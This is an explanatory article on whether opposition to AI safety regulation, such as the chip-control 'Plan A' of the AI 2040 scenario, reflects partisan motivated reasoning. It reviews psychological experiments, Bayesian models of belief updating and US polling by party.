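# Motivated reasoning, political identity and opposition to AI safety regulation

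## The claim and its parts

AI safety regulation means rules, some in force and many only proposed, that aim to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters often say that opponents reject these rules because their party or social group does, or because they would rather the danger were not real, and that they call a policy a threat to freedom without examining what it contains. Psychologists call this kind of thinking motivated reasoning and have studied it for decades, on subjects such as smoking, capital punishment and climate change. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and much of it concerns issues other than AI.

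A typical example is the dispute over *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published in July 2026. It centres on a proposed deal, Plan A, under which the United States and China would delay superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) until 2040. Factories that make AI chips, the processors on which companies train advanced models, would have to register with the government and submit to inspections. Buyers and data centres would have similar duties, and the chips would eventually carry software that let either country halt them. Several people called this an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander, a blogger who had worked on the plan, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the United States already registers and inspects the makers of drugs such as Xanax in much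 the same way. He added that the Trump administration had introduced identity checks on chip buyers and outside testing of chips in January 2026, and that as far as he knew none of the critics had commented on it.

Calling Plan A "Orwellian" does not by itself show whether a critic was acting from motive or from judgment. The critics may not have known about the January rules, which would explain why their silence looks like a double standard. Alexander writes that he did not remember hearing of those rules either. Plan A also goes further than the January rules he lists, for instance in the remote halt, and critics may have been objecting to that. It would help to know whether they had read the plan, whether they would have said the same if their own party had proposed it, and whether any change to its provisions would have satisfied them.

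### AI risk and the rules proposed

An AI risk argument holds that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse it (to build weapons or attack computer networks, for example) or because humans lose control of systems that pursue aims nobody intended. The AI Futures Project makes a strong version of this argument. It expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, sees no adequate plan for controlling it, and thinks the result could kill everyone. It argues that even if control succeeded, a tiny group of people would command the only superintelligences and could take over the world. The International AI Safety Report is more cautious. Its second edition, published in February 2026, drew on over 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging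 Risks* (2026). The report treats both misuse and loss of control as risks, but finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to the real-world danger from weapons, since making them still involves practical obstacles, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Proposed AI safety rules differ greatly in how much they demand. The less demanding ones would require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results, perhaps with outside audits. Licensing goes further by requiring a company to get permission before training or releasing a model. Chip controls track or limit AI hardware. Some proposals would stop companies from training new open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Others would pause the most advanced development.

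Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill at the far end of the range in September 2026. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described it as the work of leading progressives. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence outright, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and punish individual violators with up to 20 years in prison. A person can oppose all of that and still want test reports. The technologist Ramez Naam called Plan A "a recipe for authoritarianism" but favoured third-party audits in the same discussion. The phrase "opposition to AI safety regulation" therefore means little unless the speaker specifies which rule they mean.

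### What motivated reasoning is

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) defines motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning, and divides such wishes into two kinds. A person with an accuracy goal wants to reach a true conclusion, whatever it may be, while a person with a directional goal wants to reach a particular one. Kunda counted both as motivated reasoning, but *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) points out that most researchers now use the term only for cases where a directional goal is strong and outweighs the wish to be accurate. Opponents of AI regulation are accused of motivated reasoning in this narrower sense.

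Kunda proposes that people with a directional goal search memory for facts and rules of inference that favour the conclusion they want, and do not notice that their selection is one-sided. In her account, they accept the conclusion only if the selection adds up to a justification that could persuade a neutral observer.

This limit shows in the size of the effects. In one experiment that Kunda reviews, researchers led people to endorse a law restricting free speech. These participants then opposed the law less than a comparison group did, presumably because they wanted to think well of their own conduct. But they still opposed it, because their prior convictions limited how far their opinions shifted.

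Kunda's caffeine study shows how a researcher can test whether motives affect how people judge evidence. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. This difference alone does not prove much, since heavy consumers may already have had different beliefs about caffeine. Kunda therefore also compared heavy and light consumers among men, who presumably shared the women's prior beliefs but had nothing to fear from the article, and found no difference. Among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious.

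On Kunda's account, motivated people work at their justifications, so a long and well-argued objection to AI regulation does not prove that its author had no motive. She even suspected that wanting to be accurate while also wanting a particular answer could increase bias by making people work harder to defend that answer, though in 1990 nobody had seriously tested this. But if people can believe only what they can justify, good evidence and a clearly written rule should still have some influence on a motivated reader.

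### Four parts of the claim

The accusation that opponents are protecting their party and crying "tyranny" without reading the bill contains four claims that need different evidence.

| Part | What it asserts | What would count in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Party identity predicts opposition to AI safety regulation | Polls in which one party's supporters oppose a given rule more |
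| Causation | Party identity produces some of that opposition | Opposition that shifts when only the party attached to the rule changes |
| Distortion | Identity works by changing how people weigh evidence | People marking down the same evidence when it hurts their side, beyond what their earlier beliefs explain |
| Substitution | A general civil-liberties charge takes the place of examining the policy | Critics who make the charge without knowing the provisions, and keep it when the provisions change |

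Party membership can be associated with opposition to AI regulation without causing it. In an invented example, 70 percent of one party's voters and 30 percent of the other's distrust the federal government. In both parties, 80 percent of the distrustful and 20 percent of everyone else oppose licensing AI developers. Opposition is then 62 percent in the first party (56 points from the distrustful and 6 from the rest) and 38 percent in the second. Although party membership changed nobody's mind, a poll would find a 24-point gap between the parties because distrust is more common in the first.

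Political identity can cause an opinion without distorting how a person weighs evidence. For example, a busy voter hears that a senator from her party, whom she has trusted for years, opposes a chip bill, and she opposes it too. She would have backed the bill if the senator had. Her party connection plainly caused her opinion, but she has not misjudged any evidence about AI, because she has not looked at any. She has relied on someone whose judgment she trusts, much as a patient relies on a doctor. One may think she relies too heavily on the senator, but that is a different criticism from saying that she misjudged the evidence.

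People can also weigh evidence unfairly while reading a policy carefully. Another caffeine experiment in Kunda's review comes close to showing this. When a medical study threatened readers' own habits, they rated its methods as less sound than other readers did. Their ratings still followed the real differences between the study's stronger and weaker features, which suggests that they had read it closely. An opponent of AI regulation could similarly cite section numbers accurately while treating every fault as fatal, which would be distortion without substitution.

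Substitution can happen without party loyalty. Astral Codex Ten retells a story, whose source Alexander could not find, about a Washington insider dealing with people from Silicon Valley. He would raise an ordinary regulatory scheme, they would insist that only a world dictatorship could enforce it, and he would have to explain that the government had regulated eggs or milk that way for fifty years. If the story is true, the people from Silicon Valley made a general charge instead of examining the scheme, most likely because they knew little about how regulation works.

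A liberty objection may also target a specific provision, in which case it is about the policy whether or not it succeeds. One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected to the idea that manufacturers might one day alter home computer chips so that they could not train AI, arguing that owners should control their own machines. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A's physical taps in data centres would let governments read most of what people ask of AI.

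### Other reasons to oppose regulation

Opposition to AI safety regulation may also have explanations that don't involve partisan motives. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected dozens of reactions to the plan, and very few of them depend on party.

The most important of these is a low estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off or impossible has no reason to make sacrifices to guard against it. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought that the whole quarrel over Plan A depended on this estimate. He wrote that he would side with the detractors if he were confident that AI would remain a normal technology, and would stand closer to the plan if he expected superintelligence by 2030. Naam said he would change his mind if there were evidence of a fast takeoff in AI abilities, together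 with a risk of losing control and some sign of antisocial intent in the systems. One would expect a person with an accuracy goal to name such conditions, though Mowshowitz doubts that any evidence would meet them in practice.

Distrust of government is a separate reason to oppose regulation, and can lead someone who takes AI risk seriously to reject a remedy. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argued that past horrors came more often through the state than through commerce, and that Plan A's verification system would catch countries cheating on the deal but would not prevent governments from abusing it. The AI Futures Project quoted him at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* and disputed nearly all of what it quoted. Naam thought the proposals violated at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect speech and bar unreasonable searches.

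Some people also oppose regulation because it would restrict rights and freedoms. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok opposed large sacrifices of property rights without a much clearer view of both the danger and the solution. Even Alexander, who guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by only a few percent, calls its ban on new open-weight models a real loss of freedom. Others worry about rivalry with China, since a country that restrains its own companies may lose its lead if the other side cheats or never signs. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in model quality at perhaps eight months and doubts that Beijing would feel enough pressure to accept the deal.

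Financial interest is a motive in Kunda's sense, but it has nothing to do with political party. The AI Futures Project itself says that Plan A would cut AI companies' profits significantly, so those companies' employees have a reason to dislike it. Krier works for such a company, as does Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who called the plan "very thoughtful" but disagreed with parts of it. A financial interest is a reason to examine an argument more closely, but it cannot show that the argument is wrong. Supporters also have reputations, careers and friendships built around AI risk, and Alexander was defending a plan he had helped to make.

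These reasons can themselves result from motivated reasoning. Mowshowitz reports, without giving figures, a "remarkably high correlation" between equating chip controls with authoritarianism and denying that superintelligence is near. He suspects that some people who want to worry about governments therefore choose not to believe in superintelligence. If the correlation is real, it could also arise because people who sincerely expect AI to stay ordinary see a powerful new inspection regime as the largest danger. Both explanations predict the same pattern of opinion, so collecting more opinions will not show which is correct.

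### Survey experiments

To get further, researchers have to change something and measure the effect. They usually run a survey experiment, which randomly assigns each respondent to one of two or more versions of a questionnaire. Suppose 1,000 Republican voters read about a bill to inspect chip factories. Half are told that Republican senators wrote it and half that Democratic senators did, and the text is otherwise identical. If 40 percent of the first group and 48 percent of the second oppose the bill, the sponsor's party probably made the difference, because chance alone produces a gap of more than about six points between groups of this size only one time in twenty.

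Random assignment is what permits the inference. Republicans and Democrats differ in age, region, religion, trust in government and much else, so a plain comparison between them cannot isolate party. Two groups that a computer has drawn at random from the same people differ in none of these things, except by luck. Klein and Kunda used the same logic in the laboratory, in a study that Kunda describes. Everyone saw a man get a perfect score in a sample of a history quiz. Some participants expected to have him as their partner in the coming game and others as their opponent. Those who expected a partner judged him better at history. The role carried no information about his knowledge, and chance had decided who got which, so the difference must have come from what the participants wanted to be true. (Kunda's limit held here as well: even his future opponents rated him above average.)

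Political research rarely allows so clean a design. Researchers can't assign people to be Republicans, so they vary something that engages party identity, which usually also carries information. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, examined the two designs the field relies on most. In one, participants read about identical research methods that lead to a conclusion either welcome or unwelcome to their side. In the other, they read identical information endorsed by either their own party or the opposing one. They argue that both designs often change other things along with motive. A Republican who learns that Democrats wrote the chip bill may like it less out of loyalty, but may also reasonably guess that it contains provisions a Republican would dislike, or that the regulators who enforce it will not share Republican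 priorities. The eight-point gap in the invented survey would be evidence for causation, but it would not show whether reasoning was distorted or whether the people who called the bill Orwellian had read it.

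## How motivated reasoning differs from ordinary updating

People with no preferred conclusion still disagree about evidence, so disagreement about AI does not reveal a motive. To show that someone has unfairly discounted a piece of evidence, a researcher needs a standard for how much it should have changed that person's belief. Most researchers use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that specifies how much a belief should change given new information. They call a change that follows the rule Bayesian updating.

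### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to apply to odds. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent gives it a 0.2 chance of happening and a 0.8 chance of not happening, so the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule then takes a single multiplication:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence in the claim.

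Suppose Anna and Ben both think there is a 20 percent chance that AI is heading for catastrophe, and then an AI lab reports a dangerous incident with one of its models. Anna trusts the lab. She thinks the chance of such a report is 0.8 if AI is heading for catastrophe and only 0.2 if it is not, so her likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Her odds rise from 0.25 to 1, which is a probability of 50 percent. Ben thinks labs like to advertise how powerful their models are. He agrees with Anna about the 0.8, but puts the chance of such a report at 0.7 even if AI is not heading for catastrophe. His likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, so his odds rise only to about 0.29, which is a probability of 22 percent.

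Anna and Ben started with the same estimate, read the same report and ended 28 points apart, although neither wanted a particular answer. Ben may be wrong about the lab, but his conclusion follows from what he believes about it. A partisan gap in reactions to the report could arise in the same way if one party contained more people who share Ben's view of the lab.

### Adding a motive

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, which makes it easy to add a motive. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, uses this form to model how people judge whether a news source is truthful, and it fits other claims equally well:

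*log-odds after = log-odds before + log of the likelihood ratio + motive term*

The motive term is how much more attractive the person finds one answer than the other, multiplied by their susceptibility, meaning how far attractiveness sways them. If susceptibility is zero, the term disappears and only Bayes' rule remains. Otherwise the person behaves as if they had received an extra piece of evidence.

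Carla also starts at 20 percent and trusts the lab as much as Anna does. But she has put her savings into AI companies and would much rather the danger were not real, so her motive term is about -1.25. The table uses natural logarithms and rounded figures.

| | Log-odds before | Evidence | Motive | Log-odds after | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | -1.39 | +1.39 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Ben | -1.39 | +0.13 | 0 | -1.25 | 22% |
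| Carla | -1.39 | +1.39 | -1.25 | -1.25 | 22% |

Carla's wish has shifted her belief as much as a report would have if it were three and a half times as probable in a safe world as in a dangerous one. Anyone who records only what people believed before and after reading the actual report will find no difference between her and Ben. Asking them to explain their beliefs may not help much either. If Kunda is right that motivated people need a justification that could persuade a neutral observer, Carla will look for one, and the most convenient is that the lab is advertising its products. She will then give the same answer as Ben, and may sincerely believe it.

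More reports would help tell Carla and Ben apart only if her motive acted just once. In that case, after three independent reports of the same kind, the evidence would outweigh her motive and she would reach 82 percent. If her motive discounts every report as it did the first, she reaches 27 percent, the same as Ben. The political scientist Andrew Little proved a general version of this equivalence in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. In his model of people who have both accuracy goals and directional goals, every motivated reasoner has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person with no directional goals who would hold the same beliefs after any piece of evidence. So comparing how Republicans and Democrats respond to the same information cannot detect motivated reasoning. But the result doesn't clear someone accused of it either, because a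 Bayesian explanation of their beliefs always exists, whether or not it is true.

### How people treat arguments they dislike

Much of the research cited as evidence of political motivated reasoning compares groups in this way. In a well-known example, Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, ran two experiments with 126 and 136 students from introductory political science courses at Stony Brook University in New York. The students answered questions about their views on either gun control or affirmative action, and then saw a screen with 16 hidden arguments on that issue, of which they could open eight. Labels showed which organization had made each argument, such as the National Rifle Association (NRA) or Citizens Against Handguns, and the students knew where each organization stood.

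The students then read four arguments on each side of the other issue and rated the strength of each from 0 to 100. Taber and Lodge had taken the arguments from real parties and interest groups and edited them to be about equally long and complex. To encourage fairness, the instructions repeatedly told students to set their feelings aside and warned them that they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

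It did not work very well. On both issues, students rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. They also took slightly longer to read arguments they disagreed with, and among students with firm views or a good knowledge of politics the difference was 4 to 7 seconds, or 25 to 50 percent. In the second experiment, the students wrote down their thoughts about four of the arguments. They commented far more on the ones they disagreed with, and nearly all of those comments were hostile. When they could choose what to read, the most knowledgeable students took 70 to 75 percent of their arguments from groups on their own side. Knowledgeable opponents of stricter gun control opened, on average, six arguments from the NRA or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

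Students with firm views, and those who knew most about politics, also tended to become more extreme. After rating a balanced set of arguments about affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third of the students were on average 27 percent more extreme in their views than before. Students who had rated the two sides' arguments about equally did not become more extreme. In most comparisons, students who knew little about politics or had weak views showed little bias. Taber and Lodge attributed this to a lack of motivation and of knowledge to argue with, not to greater fairness.

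We would expect all of this if the students were like Carla, but much of it would also happen if they were like Ben. A student who has good reasons to think that gun control saves lives should expect an argument against it to contain a mistake, and may sensibly spend longer looking for one. If she finds her own side's arguments more credible, reading four from each side will strengthen her view. Taber and Lodge recognized this problem and expressed some sympathy for the idea that a carefully formed attitude deserves more weight than a new claim from a political opponent, in which case "skepticism" would be a better word than "bias". But they argued that Bayesian updating requires people to judge new evidence independently of what they already believe.

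Ben meets that requirement because he discounts the report based on what he knows about labs. If he had instead reasoned that the report must be weak evidence because catastrophe is unlikely, he would have counted his starting belief twice, once in the 20 percent and again in the likelihood ratio. People can make this error without wanting anything to be true, so an experiment can show a motive only if it rules out both this error and honest distrust.

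Republicans are much less likely than Democrats to believe that human activity is a main cause of climate change, and researchers had often explained this as people rejecting information that contradicts what they already think. Druckman and McGrath (2018) argued in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, a review that *Nature Climate Change* published the following year, that the evidence fits equally well with a public that tries to be accurate but disagrees about which sources are credible. They thought that motivated reasoning may well be common, but that the usual studies cannot identify it.

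Random assignment does not remove this difficulty, because the standard experiments that Tappin and colleagues criticise often change more than the motive. If half of the readers are told that a study found AI dangerous and half that it found AI safe, the two versions differ both in how welcome the conclusion is and in how well it fits what a reader already had reason to believe.

The evidence on who is most prone to bias is also less settled than the Stony Brook results suggest. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs after they received new information with the beliefs Bayes' rule would have produced. People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, came closer to the Bayesian result, and there was little sign that their ability magnified political bias. Both findings may be right, because knowledge of politics could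 give people more arguments for defending their views even if skill at puzzles doesn't. The evidence therefore doesn't justify assuming that the cleverest opponents of AI regulation are the most prone to motivated reasoning.

### Experiments that isolate the motive

Thaler got round this problem by giving people a message that contained no information about what he asked them to judge. In one question, participants learned that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and had to estimate the rate in 2016. He asked for the median of their beliefs, meaning the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. A computer then told them either that the answer was higher than their guess or that it was lower. The message came at random from True News, a source that was always right, or Fake News, which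 was always wrong. Participants did not know which source had sent it, and had to say how likely it was to be True News.

Suppose a Republican's median guess is 60, so she thinks the truth is as likely to be above 60 as below it. From her perspective, True News was as likely to say "higher" as "lower", and so was Fake News. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and she should trust both messages equally. Her earlier beliefs about crime, however strong, don't change this because her median already reflects them. If she trusts "higher" more, when that message would reflect badly on a Democratic president, those beliefs can't explain the difference, and a motive is the likely explanation.

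Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018 and analysed the answers of 987 Americans, who could improve their chances of winning a $10 bonus by answering accurately. On nine politically charged topics, people thought a message that favoured their preferred party was 9 percentage points more likely to be true than one that went against it. The gap was clear on eight of the nine topics individually, and it was wider among stronger partisans. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, trust in the messages fell between the two. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and confirmed the results.

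Some participants may have been cheering for their party instead of reporting what they believed. But someone who only wanted to cheer would have done so in the first guess and had no reason to move further once the message arrived. Yet participants who could revise their guesses were more likely to follow a message that suited their party. Thaler also considered whether the message simply made people think harder, and found that they spent almost as long on welcome messages as on unwelcome ones (14.6 and 14.8 seconds). The remaining explanations are possible but rather contrived, and the experiment is probably the cleanest evidence that political motives distort how people judge information.

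The effect is modest, however. On average, participants gave welcome messages about a 62 percent chance of being true and unwelcome ones about 53 percent. In Thaler's model, this corresponds to a motive term of roughly 0.19 in each direction, less than a sixth of Carla's. A term of that size would have brought her down from 50 percent to about 45. This is only a rough comparison, because people may care far more about some questions than others, and Thaler's topics did not include AI. Still, a motive can be real and leave most of the evidence's effect in place. In the essay *The Fairest Test*, a researcher in Taber and Lodge's tradition recalls being surprised to find, in study after study, that beliefs often moved towards the evidence, even among sceptics. Even Carla moved slightly towards the evidence.

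Nobody in politics tells people that the truth lies above their personal median, as Thaler's messages did. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) looked for a test that works with ordinary political information. They used the fact that the order of the evidence does not matter under Bayes' rule. Someone who learns that her party backs a proposal and then reads an argument against it should end up with the same belief as if she had read the argument first. But loyalty can make her dismiss the argument only if she already knows her party's position when she reads it.

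In Little and Nunnari's first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans judged real ballot proposals that had supporters and opponents in both parties, such as a 2024 proposal for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Little and Nunnari varied which party's politicians appeared as supporters, and whether participants saw these endorsements before or after a short argument. The endorsements changed many people's minds, but the order made no detectable difference, and the data are consistent with an extra effect of at most about one percentage point. Participants apparently treated their party's position as information rather than as a reason to ignore the argument. The design required proposals without a settled party position, but these may be the least likely to trigger motivated reasoning, since few people have much invested in issues like ranked-choice voting.

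The second experiment, again with 1,500 people, left out the parties and told each participant to write an argument for or against a proposal, with a bonus if it proved persuasive. This time it mattered when participants learned their side. Those told to argue for the proposal ended up more favourable to it than those told to argue against it, by about 7 points if they learned their side only after reading the background information and by nearly 12 if they knew it from the start. Part of this may be practical, since someone who has to write an argument will look for material to use, but the effect also extended to how people said they would vote. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. If they are right, people who argue about AI regulation in public are at greater risk than people who answer a pollster. That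 would apply both to Scott Alexander defending Plan A and to the critics who called it Orwellian.

Researchers have not agreed on how to interpret the evidence. Hutmacher and colleagues concluded in their 2025 review that it is often still unclear whether a bias measured in an experiment comes from a motive or some other process.

### How Germans read figures about AI

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, looked for motivated reasoning about AI itself. They asked German adults to read small tables of results for three uses of AI: processing residents' parking permit applications, driving cars, and predicting whether prisoners would commit another serious crime if released early. Dan Kahan and colleagues had earlier used a similar exercise to study opinions on gun control. One version of the parking table looked like this, except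 that respondents did not see the last column.

| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| AI, fully automated | 202 | 41 | 83% |

The clerks had more satisfied customers than the AI, but they handled many more applications, and the AI satisfied a larger share of its customers. Respondents had to choose whether the clerks or the AI did better. Another version swapped the figures so that the clerks did better. Two further versions used the same figures but labelled the rows Municipality A and Municipality B. These served as a placebo because respondents had no feelings about either municipality, so any errors should come only from trouble with arithmetic.

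Hemesath and Tepe recruited respondents from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. The parking study had 1,692 respondents, and a second study, on cars and prisoners, had 2,464. Before showing anyone a table, they measured respondents' attitudes to AI with a standard questionnaire about its benefits and dangers and the feelings it arouses. They also asked how far respondents agreed that the government should regulate AI more strictly. Either view might bias how a respondent read the table.

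Attitudes to AI strongly affected how people read the tables. In the parking study, respondents whose attitudes fitted the correct answer very well were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than people who saw the placebo tables, and those whose attitudes strongly conflicted with it were more than 20 points less likely. The pattern for cars was similar. For prisoners, a conflict reduced accuracy but a good fit did not improve it. Attitudes made no difference to how people read the placebo tables, which suggests that the words "artificial intelligence" caused the effect.

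Views on regulation mattered much less. They had no clear effect on how people read the parking table, and for cars there was only a slight tendency, which Hemesath and Tepe advise treating with caution. In the prisoner study, people whose views on regulation conflicted with the correct answer were up to 15 points less likely to find it. Measuring these views a second way, by asking whether individuals should judge AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves, gave similar but stronger results.

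Hemesath and Tepe call this motivated reasoning, but ordinary updating could have produced much of it. The attitude questionnaire covers both discomfort with AI and whether people think AI makes errors, and the second is a belief about what the tables report. Someone who expects AI to perform badly may see the larger number beside the clerks, find what she expected and stop there, whereas the opposite result would have made her check. Many respondents may also have been guessing, since only 52 percent of answers in the parking study were correct and chance would give 50. A person who cannot work out a proportion has some reason to rely on what she already believes. Hemesath and Tepe accept that respondents may have been unsure how reliable the figures were, and suggest a follow-up that would attribute the same table to an independent scientific body or to a partisan think tank.

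The study offers little evidence about why people oppose AI safety regulation, because respondents never judged a rule and no table concerned a catastrophe or the loss of human control. Where views on regulation did affect the answers, the analysis combined people who wanted stricter rules and missed a good result for AI with people who did not want them and missed a good result for humans, so it gives no reason to think that opponents of regulation read evidence less fairly than supporters do. Wanting stricter rules was also only loosely correlated with disliking AI (0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match), so a bias that comes from disliking AI is not simply a bias in favour of regulating it. The effects also did not differ much between respondents of different political ideologies, though the groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

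## How far party divides opinion on AI risk and regulation

Ordinary polls are enough to test the first part of the claim, that party identity predicts opposition to AI safety regulation. But pollsters ask about four different things: whether people worry about AI, whether they expect a catastrophe, whether they want rules, and whether they trust whoever would enforce them. A person's answer to one question may not predict their answer to another. Someone may fear superintelligence but trust no government to control it, or enjoy using chatbots but still want inspectors to test them.

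The polls also vary in quality, and the most dependable ones recruit people at random. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports two Pew Research Center surveys that recruited people from randomly selected home addresses across the country. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a later Pew survey. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a random-sample poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) describes a nationally representative survey of US citizens.

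Two other polls need more caution. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland, relied on online panels that people volunteer to join. But respondents saw a briefing and the best arguments from both sides before they answered, and experts from each side had checked the material, which strengthens the poll. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a web poll of likely voters. The institute campaigns for government action against extreme AI risks, so it has an interest in the result.

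| Topic | Poll and date | Sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| Concern | Labow, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| Catastrophe (nearest item) | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | There is a serious risk of losing control of AI, and Congress should ensure it is addressed | 87% | 82% |
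| Rules | Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025 | 1,202 adults | AI that makes important decisions about people should have to pass a government test first | 81% | 84% |
| Rules | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 citizens | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| Rules | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Support a formal safety review of advanced models before release | 64% | 66% |
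| Rules | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Prefer a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation | 73% | 56% |
| Trust | Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | 3,605 adults | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% |
| Trust | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 74% | 61% |

### Concern and belief in catastrophe

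Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, but in 2023 the reverse was true. According to Anderson and Bishop, about 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI that year. By June 2025 Republicans had become less worried and Democrats more so, and the parties were level. A year later, 61 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans told the AI Policy Institute that they were more concerned than excited, and in September 2026 there was a 22-point gap between the parties over whether AI is developing too fast. These questions differ, so they can't show how quickly the parties are moving apart, but Democrats have become more worried relative to Republicans at each step since 2023.

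Republicans and Democrats agree more about keeping AI under human control than about how fast it should develop. Roughly eight in ten adults want the government to make human control of AI a high priority, and Labow reports similar shares in both parties. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) write in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Republicans care more about economic growth and competition with countries such as China, while Democrats care more about limiting environmental harm. A Republican may therefore share a Democrat's fear of losing control of AI and still not want to slow it down.

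Some of the gap between Democrats and Republicans in concern about AI may come from the jobs they hold rather than their party. Among employed people in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 50 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Brookings (2026) found that 62 of the 100 US counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, and attributed this to where different occupations cluster rather than to ideology.

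None of these polls measures belief in catastrophe cleanly. The AI Policy Institute's statement about losing control comes closest, but it makes two assertions at once, so someone who thinks the risk is small but still wants Congress to look into it cannot say so. The high agreement in both parties therefore does not show how many people accept an AI risk argument, or whether Democrats accept one more often than Republicans.

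### Support for rules

Party matters least when a question describes a specific safeguard. In the Program for Public Consultation's survey, more than 80 percent of each party wanted government tests for AI that makes important decisions about people, such as those in hiring or health care. Support was this high even though between 59 and 69 percent of respondents found the arguments against such rules convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. More respondents, between 77 and 84 percent, found the arguments in favour convincing. But the proposed tests would look for bias, legal violations and security weaknesses, so the survey is mainly about everyday harms.

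The AI Policy Institute asked about more severe dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. After reading arguments for and against, 65 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats supported government testing of advanced models, and nearly equal shares supported a formal review before release. About half of each party would also let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law. Both safety questions included a statement that the federal government or White House officials were already pursuing the idea. With Donald Trump as president, this may have reassured Republicans and put off Democrats, but the poll did not test the questions without that statement. It also surveyed only about 350 people from each party, so a nine-point difference could be due to chance.

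Party gaps are wider on questions about stronger measures or the government's record. Republicans were 17 points less likely than Democrats to prefer a temporary ban to no regulation, and 24 points less likely to say that the government had done too little. The 24-point gap may partly reflect Democrats' disapproval of the Trump administration and Republicans' approval of it.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI regulation is less partisan than those issues, but people still divide mainly by party when a question names two presidential candidates.

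Party may matter more among officeholders. For *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials about six months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and another 504 about six months after it. Overall, 64 percent agreed that the government should regulate AI. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but support rose in both parties, and by 2023 a majority of Republicans backed regulation.

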